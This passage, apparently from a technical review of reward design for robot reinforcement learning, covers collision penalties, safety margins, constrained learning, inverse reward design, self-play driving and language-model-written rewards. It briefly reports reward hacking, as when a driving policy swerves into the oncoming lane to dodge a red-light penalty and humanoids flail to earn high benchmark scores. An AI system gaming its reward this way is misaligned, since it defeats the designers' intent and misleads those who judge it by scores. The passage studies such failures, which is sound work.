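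Eftekhar and colleagues also tried giving the policy the exact dimensions of the robot's body, without a collision penalty. The collision rate stayed about the same, at 8.0%. Either the policy could already infer what it needed from the cameras, or the dimensions didn't help when collisions only slowed the robot down.

### Penalising contact or closeness

A penalty for contact is the same whether the robot passes one millimetre or one metre from an obstacle. If the reward function also penalises time, the best path is the shortest one that doesn't touch anything. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) tested what happens to such a path when the obstacles grow.

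A simulated industrial arm had to reach around two pillars that it could not sense. The pillars stood in almost the same places in every episode, so the arm could learn roughly where they were. In training, their radius was always 3 centimetres. The basic reward subtracted 0.2 for each step the arm spent inside a pillar, and the arm could pass through and carry on. One version added a penalty that rose from 0 at 8 centimetres from a pillar's surface to 1.5 at the surface. Other versions kept the basic reward but raised the penalty for contact to 5 or 10.

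| Reward | Training runs | Closest approach in training conditions | Safe success, 3 cm pillars | Safe success, 4 cm | Safe success, 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact penalty 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Contact penalty 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Contact penalty 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Contact penalty 0.2 plus charge for closeness | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

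Safe success means reaching the goal without touching a pillar. In the training conditions, the four rewards look about equally good, so a designer who tested only there would have no reason to prefer the penalty for closeness. When the pillars were thicker, the arms that had learned to skim past the surface ran into it. Making the contact penalty 50 times as large helped in only a few runs, because the penalty gives an arm no reason to move farther from a pillar once its path is clear.

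Letting the arm sense the pillars didn't solve the problem either. With the basic reward, arms that received the pillars' positions and distances still collided in 83% of episodes with the thickest pillars. Hao suggests that contact lowered the reward too little to make a detour worthwhile, but did not test this.

The penalty for closeness made paths about 19% longer and kept the arm from reaching some of the furthest goals. Doubling the penalty prevented three of ten runs from learning to reach the goal. The arm also learned a fixed safety margin from 3-centimetre pillars, so the margin would eventually be too small if the pillars kept getting larger.

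Keeping one's distance is a hint by Knox and colleagues' standard, because a near miss with a pillar harms nobody. In this experiment, the hint made the behaviour carry over to conditions outside training. A designer could instead vary the pillars' size during training, which Hao deliberately did not do.

### Whether a collision should end the episode

If the robot can continue after a collision, it loses C each time but still collects G. Setting out is then better than standing still as long as the expected number of collisions on the way is below G/C, which is one per trip when both are 20. The shortcut is now better than the detour if q < D/C. G no longer affects this choice, so the robot takes the same care on short and long routes. Ending the episode, as CaRL does, makes a collision worse for a robot that has more reward left to collect.

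Hao let the arm continue after a collision because, in preliminary runs where collisions ended the episode, arms trained without the proximity penalty ended up colliding in every training episode. Hao treats this as a failure to learn. If those runs used the same collision penalty of 0.2, the reward was at least partly responsible, since a full episode of 100 steps incurred at least 5 points in step penalties, and an early collision ended the episode with a much smaller total penalty.

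After a collision, the learning program can treat the crash as the end of all future reward, and the simulator can move the robot to a new starting place. Designers usually do both. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, using a wheeled robot that navigates among obstacles by lidar.

The robot received 10 for reaching the goal and −10 for a collision, plus a reward for progress. The learning program recorded every collision as the end of an episode, so no later reward could offset the penalty. But the simulator let the robot continue from where it had collided until it reached a fixed number of collisions. The program also discarded the first step after each collision if that step was free of contact, so that the robot would not learn to rely on recovering. In tests, any collision still counted as failure.

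With a budget of two collisions, the robot needed at least 36.7% fewer training steps to reach success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% than with an immediate reset. At the end of training, its average success rate over ten runs was 96% on the training map and 80% on a map it had never seen, compared with 93% and 74% with an immediate reset. The likely reason is that a robot early in training crashes most often in narrow gaps, and an immediate reset takes it away from the places where it most needs practice.

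Raising the budget further, to 50 retries, made the robot do worse throughout training than it did with immediate resets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the robot getting stuck against an obstacle and repeatedly hitting it in the same way, which fills the program's memory with near-identical failures. To support this explanation, they added a filter that stored a collision only if the robot had turned by at least 3 degrees. With a budget of 50, the filter discarded 94% of collisions, and the choice of budget then had much less effect on the final success rate.

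On three real robots, the policy trained with a budget of two collisions completed courses where the standard policy got stuck or hit something. These were demonstrations, with too few trials to measure a success rate. The simulated results are stronger and suggest that some of the harm designers attribute to collision penalties may come from the reset.

### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

In all of these experiments, the designers chose a collision penalty and then found out how many collisions the robot had. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on collisions, and the training program adjusts the penalty until the robot meets that limit.

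The robot trains on its ordinary reward minus λ for each collision, where λ (lambda) is called the multiplier. In the standard form of the method, the program updates the multiplier after each batch of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(c − d))

Here c is the average number of collisions per episode in the batch, d is the limit, and η is a step size. With a limit of 0.02 and η = 50, λ rises by 4 if the robot averages 0.10 collisions per episode and falls by 0.5 if it averages 0.01. The multiplier λ starts at zero, so the robot can explore early in training, and then rises while collisions exceed the limit. This resembles the growing penalty that Knox and colleagues proposed, except that the limit determines where the growth stops. In a more crowded building, the same limit leads to a higher multiplier, which the designer doesn't have to find by hand.

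Tuning reward weights by hand is a burden. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, cite a reward for a legged robot with 16 terms and 11 different weights. They compared several ways of setting weights on a simulated 60-kilogram four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for walking forward and was supposed to keep its body from tilting more than about 10 degrees in any direction.

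A method that adjusts multipliers during training did not keep the robot within its tilt limit. The robot reached tilts of about 20 degrees, with an estimated 2% chance of exceeding the limit at any moment. With a fixed penalty, chosen by trying many values, it exceeded the limit only three times in 25,000 steps. One likely reason is that the multiplier starts near zero and needs many updates to reach a useful size, and the robot breaks the limit in the meantime. These violations may not matter in a simulator, where only the final policy has to be safe, but each one could be a fall for a heavy robot that learns on real ground.

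Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong therefore proposed a method called ROGER, which calculates the weights directly from how close the robot is to its limit. With a single limit, the rule is

weight on the penalty = (tilt/limit)², up to a maximum of 1

weight on walking forward = 1 − weight on the penalty

The reward for walking keeps 75% of its weight at half the permitted tilt and none at the limit, where the robot learns only to straighten up. The method uses a cautious estimate of the tilt that allows for the random movements of exploration.

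With ROGER, the robot exceeded the limit once in 50,000 steps and learned to walk at 0.6 metres per second, as fast as with no tilt penalty. With the fixed penalty, it reached about 0.3 metres per second. (The paper also reports the improvement as 50%, which doesn't match those speeds.) A real robot of the same weight then learned to walk from scratch in five trials of about an hour each, without falling.

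This is good evidence that a program can replace some of the tuning, but it concerns tilt. A robot tilts gradually, so the program can adjust the weights before the robot falls. A collision count rises only after the robot has hit something, so a designer would have to use something like the distance to the nearest obstacle instead. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong say that their method doesn't yet handle limits that depend on the robot's surroundings. It also relies on the robot's dynamics being fairly gentle. On a simulated one-legged hopper, which has harsher dynamics, it reduced tilt and effort but could not guarantee that the robot stayed upright.

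The designer must still choose the limit. For tilt or motor torque, they can base it on the hardware. For collisions, a limit of zero causes trouble in the update rule above, even though it is the obvious choice. The measured rate can never be below zero, so the multiplier can rise but never fall, and every accidental collision during exploration makes the robot more cautious. With any other limit, the designer must say how many collisions are acceptable, a judgement that a penalty leaves implicit. Stating it is an advantage, since people can compare "one collision per 1,000 trips" with the record of human workers more easily than they can judge a penalty of 200.

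A robot can also meet a limit on its average collision rate while crashing often in one place. If it never crashes in nine training buildings and crashes on 20% of trips in the tenth, it meets a limit of 2%. Meeting the limit in training does not create a safety margin either. As Hao points out, these methods usually count only contact, so a robot may satisfy the limit by skimming past obstacles and then hit larger ones. Hao suggests combining a multiplier with a cost based on clearance, but has not tested this.

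Another approach is to check each action before the robot arm carries it out. Pham and colleagues proposed a final network layer that replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. The arm can then practise without a penalty large enough to discourage it from attempting the task, although the layer needs to know where the obstacles are.

A designer can also leave part of the choice open until after training. In *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019), Meyer, Robinson and colleagues gave a simulated boat information about its own reward function as an input, so that one trained agent could range from staying close to its path to putting obstacle avoidance ahead of almost everything else. With stationary obstacles, its success rate varied between 84% and 100% depending on the strategy.

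## One reward for many environments

A fixed collision penalty makes a robot more cautious on some routes than on others, so a reward tuned in one building may need retuning in the next. A more basic problem is that good behaviour in the training environments doesn't show that the reward is right, because many different reward functions produce the same behaviour there.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an engineer who expects her robot to drive over lawns and dirt paths. Her reward function favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. She never thought of lava, so when the robot comes across some, the reward for driving over it is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in.

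Suppose a designer gives a garden robot a reward of −1 for each cell of path and −3 for each cell of grass, and leaves lava at the default value of 0. In the training garden, which has no lava, the robot can reach its goal over eight cells of path or four cells of grass. The path returns −8 and the grass −12, so the robot takes the path, as the designer wants. It would have done the same if the reward for lava had been −10 or +10. In a new garden with a shortcut over four cells of lava, the shortcut returns 0, so the robot takes it. Further tests in gardens without lava could not have revealed the mistake.

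### Which changes to a reward survive new dynamics

A reward can also fail in a building with the same rooms and floor plan if the robot's actions have different effects there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies which changes to a reward function do not change the best policies. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number keeps the best policies the same under any dynamics, and so does potential-based shaping if the discount factor stays the same.

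Other changes, such as the corridor hint of +1 for each step nearer the goal, are safe only under particular dynamics. A less obvious example moves reward between an action's possible results while keeping the average the same. Suppose a robot driving through a doorway slips 10% of the time in training and 50% of the time in a new building with a polished floor.

| Reward function | Gets through | Slips | Average in training | Average on the polished floor |
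|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −10 | −1 | −5 |
| Altered reward | −2.5 | 12.5 | −1 | 5 |

In training, both reward functions give the doorway the same average reward, so the same policies are best under each. On the polished floor, the robot often slips, so the altered reward encourages driving through the doorway.

The paper proves that such an alteration always exists. For any true reward, any two sets of dynamics and any choice of average rewards in the new environment, some reward function produces those averages wherever the dynamics differ, yet has the same averages as the true reward throughout training.

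No designer would deliberately reward a robot for slipping, so the theorem matters more for programs that infer a reward from data, such as an expert's behaviour. Even unlimited data from the training building can't rule out the altered reward. The theorem also requires a reward that varies with the state in which the robot ends up. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, it can't be shifted between outcomes. But a designer who then writes −1 for driving through the doorway has built the training building's slip rate into the reward, and −1 is too small a penalty for the polished floor.

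### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot should not take its reward function literally. In inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true objective, and takes into account the environment for which the designer wrote it. The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

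P(written reward | true reward w) = exp(β·J) / Z(w)

J is the average true return, according to w, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. At β = 0 the designer picks a reward at random, and at a high β they nearly always pick one that produces the best behaviour. Z(w), the sum of exp(β·J) over all the rewards the designer could have written, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

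Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, called the posterior:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β·J) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot has seen the written reward. Without Z(w), the formula would favour any w that gives high rewards to all behaviour, even though such a w doesn't explain why the designer preferred one reward to another.

In the garden, suppose that the true reward for a cell of path is −1, for grass −3 or −1, and for lava −10 or +10, with all four combinations equally likely at first. For simplicity, suppose also that the designer had two options, a reward that sends the robot along the path and one that sends it over the grass. Let β be 0.5. If grass is really worth −3, the path returns −8 and the grass −12, and the designer writes the first reward with probability

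e^(−4) / (e^(−4) + e^(−6)) = 0.88

If grass is really worth −1, crossing the grass returns −4, and the probability is only 0.12. Seeing a reward that leads along the path therefore makes the robot fairly sure that grass is worth −3. The robot learns nothing about lava, because the value of lava did not affect any behaviour in the training garden.

The table applies these probabilities to a new garden, where the robot can choose between eight cells of path, four of grass and four of lava.

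| True reward for grass, lava | Posterior probability | Return by path | Return over grass | Return over lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −10 | 44% | −8 | −12 | −40 |
| −3, +10 | 44% | −8 | −12 | +40 |
| −1, −10 | 6% | −8 | −4 | −40 |
| −1, +10 | 6% | −8 | −4 | +40 |
| Average | | −8 | −11 | 0 |
| Worst case | | −8 | −12 | −40 |

A robot that maximises the average return still drives into the lava, because the possible gain and loss cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot ignores its uncertainty and acts as if the average reward were the true one. They instead have the robot choose the route whose worst possible return is highest, which here is the path.

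Worst-case planning needs a reference point. Adding the same amount to the features of every option doesn't affect a robot that maximises the average, but it can change which option has the best worst case. If the designer treats one option as the zero point, the robot chooses another only if it is better under every reward the robot considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the average conditions in the training environment worked best. They suggest this was because their test maps resembled the training maps, so the best choice may differ elsewhere.

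### Tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava. They measured how often the robot's route crossed lava.

In the easiest version, the robot could identify every terrain, including lava, and only the reward for lava was unreliable. In another version, it had two sensors that agreed on every terrain in training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that followed the written reward literally sometimes went to the lava, much as a boat may chase points even when they no longer go along with winning. A robot using inverse reward design accounted for the fact that the designer could equally well have based the reward on the other sensor, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised. In both versions, the robot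 using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal one.

The harder versions gave the robot 50 noisy measurements of each cell and no label for lava. When the written reward was a weighted sum of these measurements, inverse reward design worked about as well as in the easy versions. It did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and target, and then based the reward on the classifier's output. The classifier has to put lava into one of those three categories. If it labels a lava cell as a target, the robot loses the information it needs to detect that the cell is unfamiliar.

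The method can therefore handle terrain that the designer never thought of, but only if the robot's measurements distinguish it from other terrain and one of the candidate rewards is close to the intended one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described only by its colour values, where probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue would match what the designer wants.

Computing the posterior also takes a lot of computation, because each term in Z(w) requires working out how the robot would behave under another reward the designer might have written. That is quick in a small grid world, but for a policy trained by reinforcement learning it could mean a full training run per term. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. In the first, they sampled a limited number of possible rewards. In the second, they treated the written reward as if the designer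 had shown the robot β demonstrations of the resulting behaviour, and inferred the true reward from those.

Excessive caution may be harder to fix. In the garden, a robot that plans for the worst case would avoid the unknown terrain even if it were worth +10 per cell. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason, and suggest that it ask the designer when unsure. A robot that never asked might hardly move in a real building, because almost everything there differs slightly from what it saw in training.

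### A separate reward for each environment

If one environment doesn't determine the reward, the designer can use several. Designers usually adjust a single reward until it works in all of them, which is frustrating because a change that makes it work in one environment often stops it working in another. Many of the rewards people wrote for Hungry Thirsty worked in some layouts but not others. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and had a program combine them.

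Averaging the weights would not work, since each reward may use a different scale and contain arbitrary values for things that are absent from its environment. The program instead uses the behaviour that each reward produces in its own environment. It multiplies the likelihoods:

P(w | all written rewards) ∝ P(w) · P(reward 1 | w) · P(reward 2 | w) · …

Suppose the designer sets the reward for grass to −3 in the first garden, and the robot takes eight cells of path instead of four of grass. This suggests that a cell of grass is worse than two cells of path. In a second garden, the choice is between twelve cells of path and three of grass, and the designer wants the robot to cross the grass. A reward of −1 for grass does this, although it would have failed in the first garden. The second choice suggests that a cell of grass is better than four cells of path, so together the two rewards place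 the penalty for grass at roughly two to four times the penalty for path.

Ratner and colleagues first tested this with 30 people recruited online, who set the weights for five grid maps with sliders. Another 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a table, a vase, and a person's head and torso. Everyone used both methods. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and scored 84.6% higher for ease of use. In new environments, regret, the true return lost compared with the best possible route, was 69.8% lower.

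The extra inference explains only part of the improvement. When Ratner and colleagues also treated the single reward as evidence, its results on the grid maps improved, but separate rewards still led to significantly lower regret.

In further tests on grid maps with five kinds of terrain in total, separate rewards did better than a single reward when each map contained three or four kinds. With only two kinds per map, both methods were easy, and with all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as the single one. With three, seven or nine maps instead of five, the two methods no longer differed significantly in time, but separate rewards still gave lower regret.

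Maps on which many different rewards produced the right route took little time, but they gave less information about the true reward. A designer who picks only easy environments may therefore finish sooner and end up with a reward that transfers poorly.

The participants had an easier job than a real designer, because Ratner and colleagues showed them the route the robot should take. This was necessary to measure regret against a known true reward, but designers often discover what they want only when they see a robot do something else. The program also planned with the average of the posterior, so it offered no special protection against terrain missing from all the maps.

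### Letting the system choose the next test

The choice of environments then becomes important. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, had a program propose the next environment, after which the designer revises the reward and the program updates its posterior. It picks the environment M with the highest expected information gain:

gain(M) = H(w) − average of H(w | the designer's reward for M)

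H is the entropy, which measures the program's remaining uncertainty about the true reward w. In the garden example, the penalty for crossing one cell of grass equals that for crossing between two and four cells of path. A garden with a choice of eighteen cells of path or three of grass would give the program no new information, because every plausible reward favours the grass. With nine cells of path or three of grass, the best route differs between plausible rewards, so the designer's answer would roughly halve the remaining range.

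He and Dragan tested their method on a simplified driving task in which a car must merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. They compared it with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, whose true reward they knew, their method led to lower regret than either alternative.

He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each method. Since nobody knew the experts' true rewards, they counted violations of seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The rewards designed with the proposed environments led to the fewest violations on average in new environments. The experts also judged that the car behaved worse in the proposed environments than in the crowded ones, so the program had found more situations where the current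 reward failed.

Some of these situations looked easy, such as a road with only two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash. In others the car narrowly missed another vehicle without violating any of the seven criteria, so a search for violations would not have found them. Crowded environments were less useful, probably because the experts had already dealt with close traffic in earlier rounds.

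The results are encouraging, but the violation counts measure only part of what the experts wanted. The program has to plan a route for every candidate reward in every candidate environment, and He and Dragan leave open how to combine this with reinforcement learning. It also can't propose anything missing from the simulator, so the designer will never get a question about lava if nobody has added it to the set of possible gardens.

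### Policies that have met only copies of themselves

These methods address rewards that are wrong in a new environment. A policy can also fail there even when the reward is right, because it learned to earn that reward only under its training conditions. For a self-driving car, those conditions include the other drivers.

Large-scale driving experiments often use self-play, in which one policy controls all the cars and learns from their combined experience. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) present BehaviorBench, a set of tests that puts such policies among unfamiliar drivers. They trained policies for up to 10¹¹ agent steps. Each step is a tenth of a second of driving by one car, so the maximum is about 300 years of driving. One version had a simple reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The other had a complex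 reward that also covered comfort, position in the lane and other factors.

Under the simple reward, the cars almost never caused collisions with copies of themselves. They caused about ten times as many among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of rules for keeping to a lane and adjusting speed to the car in front. Further training did not steadily reduce this rate. The complex reward gave the same pattern with a larger gap, although its collision penalty was six times as large. A larger penalty doesn't give the policy any experience of drivers who behave differently.

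Distelzweig and colleagues also scored several planners on 1,000 scenes with many interactions between vehicles. A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise its score depends on comfort and position in the lane. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

| Planner | Self-play traffic | Rule-based traffic | Recorded human drivers |
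|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy, simple reward | 59 | 45 | 37 |
| Rule-based planner (PDM) | 29 | 24 | 21 |
| Model that imitates human drivers (SMART) | 34 | 28 | 38 |
| PDM combined with the self-play policy | 74 | 57 | 52 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training partners. The collision rates support this, but the scores are weaker evidence. The rule-based planner had no training partners, yet it also scored higher in self-play traffic than in rule-based traffic. Self-play traffic thus seems easier in general, perhaps because its drivers are good at avoiding collisions. The recorded drivers are a harsh test because a recording can't brake for a car that does something unexpected. Even so, the model trained on human driving did best in that traffic, which suggests that familiarity with the other drivers matters.

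The combined planner in the last row drives by rules whenever it finds an acceptable route. Otherwise, it simulates each of the self-play policy's preferred actions for one second and chooses the best. This kept most of the policy's ability to negotiate while screening out some of its mistakes.

### One policy for many reward weightings

GigaFlow, a system from Apple, varies the training partners by varying their rewards. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, gave each simulated road user its own random weights on a shared list of terms. The terms reward reaching goals and keeping to the lane, and penalise collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and abrupt movements. An agent with weights c₁, c₂ and so on learns to maximise the return from

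R = c₁·r₁ + c₂·r₂ + c₃·r₃ + …

where each r is one term of the reward. A single network controls every agent and receives that agent's weights as an input, a technique called reward conditioning. Some agents therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. No agent can see the weights of the others, so it has to cope with drivers whose priorities it doesn't know.

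Reward conditioning also lets a designer adjust the reward weights after training. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a smaller policy this way and tested the effect of such adjustments. Halving the speed limit in the reward lowered the average speed by 2.2 metres per second, and dividing the collision weight by ten raised the collision rate from 3.7% to 4.9%. Changing the weight for lane alignment had almost no effect. A policy like this might also reduce the compute needed for inverse reward design, because a designer can use one network to see how a robot would behave under many candidate rewards without retraining.

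GigaFlow's agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation in under ten days, on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost under $8,000. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the trained policy on three driving benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best earlier result on each. On Waymax, which starts from recorded traffic, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged that it could have avoided only five. Most of the others involved simulated cars that swerved into the policy's car or scenarios that began with a collision already under way.

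In another test, GigaFlow agents travelled over 3 million kilometres on average between incidents. Comparing this with American drivers' average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash is misleading, because all the cars in the test were GigaFlow agents with weights that prioritised safety. BehaviorBench found that self-play policies do well among similar agents even when they do badly among other agents.

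The benchmark results are better evidence because they involve unfamiliar traffic, but they may still be a fairly weak test. On nuPlan, GigaFlow scored 93.8, while a rule-based planner that mainly follows its lane and checks for collisions scored about 92. Jaeger and colleagues came within a point of GigaFlow's score with a thousandth of the data, although they trained in nuPlan itself. They suspect that random reward weights increase the training needed because the network has to learn many policies at once.

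The contrast with BehaviorBench doesn't prove that random rewards made the difference either, because GigaFlow also trained for ten times as many steps, added noise to its simulations, and stretched and reflected its maps. Distelzweig and colleagues consider reward conditioning highly effective, but they note that the designer still has to choose the range from which to draw the training weights, instead of choosing one set. *SHRED* (2026) points out that GigaFlow's cars, cyclists and pedestrians all use the same model of movement and receive their goals in the same way, so they may differ less from one another than real road users do.

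### The reward or the training partners?

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to follow GigaFlow's approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, and their results show how the two kinds of failure differ. They trained policies with random reward weights on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use them on a real car. The weights produced varied drivers. Pairs of cars that both had very low collision weights made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. But on one set of CARLA routes the policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for GigaFlow. Their networks were a tenth of the size of GigaFlow's, had far less training and were not trained on CARLA's maps.

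Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations by one policy. In about 84%, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction, but the training reward penalised only touching the line while the light was red. In the other 16%, the car avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane, which the stop line did not cover. This is reward hacking, and better training partners would not have prevented it. Sisask and colleagues propose adding a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red.

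Other failures depended on how nearby vehicles behaved. When overtaking, the car sometimes met an oncoming vehicle, both braked, and neither moved again. Self-play partners could have learned to resolve the standoff, but CARLA's vehicles did not. The reward already favours getting past, because a blocked car reaches no more waypoints.

Scoring the bad behaviour with the reward as written, as for a single environment, separates most of these cases.

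| Failure | Does the behaviour lower the return? | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Driving around a red stop line | No, it avoids a penalty | A better penalty |
| Uncomfortable driving under the simple reward | No, the reward omits comfort | A term for comfort |
| Causing collisions in unfamiliar traffic | Yes | More varied training partners |
| Getting stuck while overtaking | Yes | Partners that don't always cooperate |

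By this test, the tenfold rise in collisions comes mainly from the training partners. The policy and its reward were the same in both kinds of traffic, and the reward correctly penalised the crashes. But in self-play, the reward also shapes the partners. If every car has a strong incentive to avoid collisions, no car learns to handle a driver who doesn't care about them. Random reward weights can help with this even if the designer already knows the right weights for the deployed car.

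Giving way at junctions doesn't fit neatly into either group. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop line from the cars changed who gave way in only one encounter. The policy had evidently found its own way of deciding who goes first, which works as long as both drivers use it. A human driver on the main road would expect priority. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may fail to coordinate safely with people for this reason, and adds a reward for behaving like a model trained on human driving.

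A designer could try to penalise a car for failing to give way, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car has yielded. A car may slow down without stopping, or pass safely because the other driver chose to wait. They suggest learning when and how to give way from human driving data instead.

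## Rewards written by language models or learned from feedback

When nobody can find a rule for good behaviour, as with giving way at junctions, a designer can use a model to help produce the reward. A language model can write the reward function as code, or a neural network trained on examples or human judgements can compute the reward directly. Either way, the designer still needs a way to tell good behaviour from bad, and most of the difficulties in this section come from that need.

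### A loop of writing, training and revising

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the trial and error by which most people design rewards. Their system, which used the language model GPT-4, works in rounds:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy on each reward function that runs.
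3. A separate task score, called the fitness function, grades each trained policy. In 20 of the 29 tasks it records only success or failure.
4. The best reward function goes back to the language model, with a record of how each of its terms changed during training. The language model writes 16 revised versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds and producing 80 reward functions. The record of individual reward terms is useful because a success rate alone doesn't show which term to change. Leaving out this record lowered the average score on nine of the tasks by 28.6%.

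The paper reports that the resulting rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, which covered ten kinds of simulated robot. This figure seems to include ties, judging by the paper's counts for the two groups of tasks. The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put the language model's rewards at a disadvantage. But the search selected the model's rewards with the same fitness function used in the final comparison, which favoured them.

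Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness function may not match what people want. For a running humanoid, they replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments and showed 20 people videos of the results. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with the comments. It ran a little slower but more steadily.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows how much the rewards in a single round can differ. In its example, a language model wrote eight reward functions for training a simulated robot arm to press a button, and all eight passed the automatic checks for coding errors. After a million training steps on each, the policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. The Eureka method then had the language model revise the best reward, which included terms for reaching, pressing and centring.

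A success rate of 0% can mean that a reward describes the wrong task or just that it is hard to learn from. On four other arm tasks, the researchers checked whether each of about 600 rewards scored an expert demonstration higher than random movement, and all of them did. Language models thus seem to avoid the crudest errors on such tasks, although a reward can pass this check and still score some other behaviour higher than the expert's.

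### Which parts of the loop help

The same paper introduces BIRD, a common framework for testing these methods. The researchers compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five methods trained 40 policies per search. The sixth, CARD, trained one policy per round and used about a tenth as much training. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidate rewards instead of only the best one, did best overall, and the results of the other five were hard to tell apart.

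The researchers then tested 30 design choices from these methods and their own ideas, switching on one at a time across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by task success
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work.

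With 30 comparisons, chance alone could make about one choice look clearly helpful. The other 26 included giving the language model the simulator's source code and tips on reward engineering.

With a fixed budget of 16 rewards, results on seven of ten arm tasks were about the same whether the language model wrote all 16 at once or revised them over several rounds. Revising with feedback helped on the other three, which were harder. The researchers suggest that later rounds mostly adjust the rewards' weights.

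They also built two simple recipes, starting from a method called RDA. In RDA, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, rates how well each policy completed the task from frames of its behaviour. They tested 24 variations of RDA on four tasks and chose one, which they call ERA-U. Among other changes, the language model explains its design before writing the code, and the vision-language model receives the robot's measured states as well as the images. The second recipe, ERA-S, differs only in ranking rewards by the benchmark's own reward or success signal.

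ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, and both kept their places when the researchers excluded the tasks used to develop them. ERA-U had no access to the benchmark's score while searching for a reward, although the researchers had used success rates to choose the recipe. The results suggest that a few simple choices are enough to do well on these benchmarks.

### High scores for strange behaviour

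To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies. They rated whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. The table shows how closely their completion ratings followed the benchmark's score, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking.

| Tasks | Rank correlation between human ratings and score |
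|---|---|
| Simple arm tasks (Meta-World) | 0.78 |
| Simple running, balancing and reaching (MuJoCo) | 0.57 |
| Helping a patient (Assistax) | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 0.26 |

Of 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the clips show humanoids flailing wildly. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the benchmark's hand-written reward is at least partly at fault, not only the rewards from the language model. Low-scoring humanoids looked no better, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. The score was therefore a poor guide to gait, but the evidence doesn't show that a higher score made the gait worse.

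In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. A separate reward in the same benchmark, meant to represent the patient's preferences, gave this policy a poor score.

Both raters had co-written the paper and knew the study's purpose, but not which method had produced each clip. They agreed fairly well on completion (correlation 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). Some of the low correlations in the table may also be due to the raters, who often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target on the patient tasks. Neither weakness casts much doubt on the findings about flailing humanoids and the force of 3 kilonewtons.

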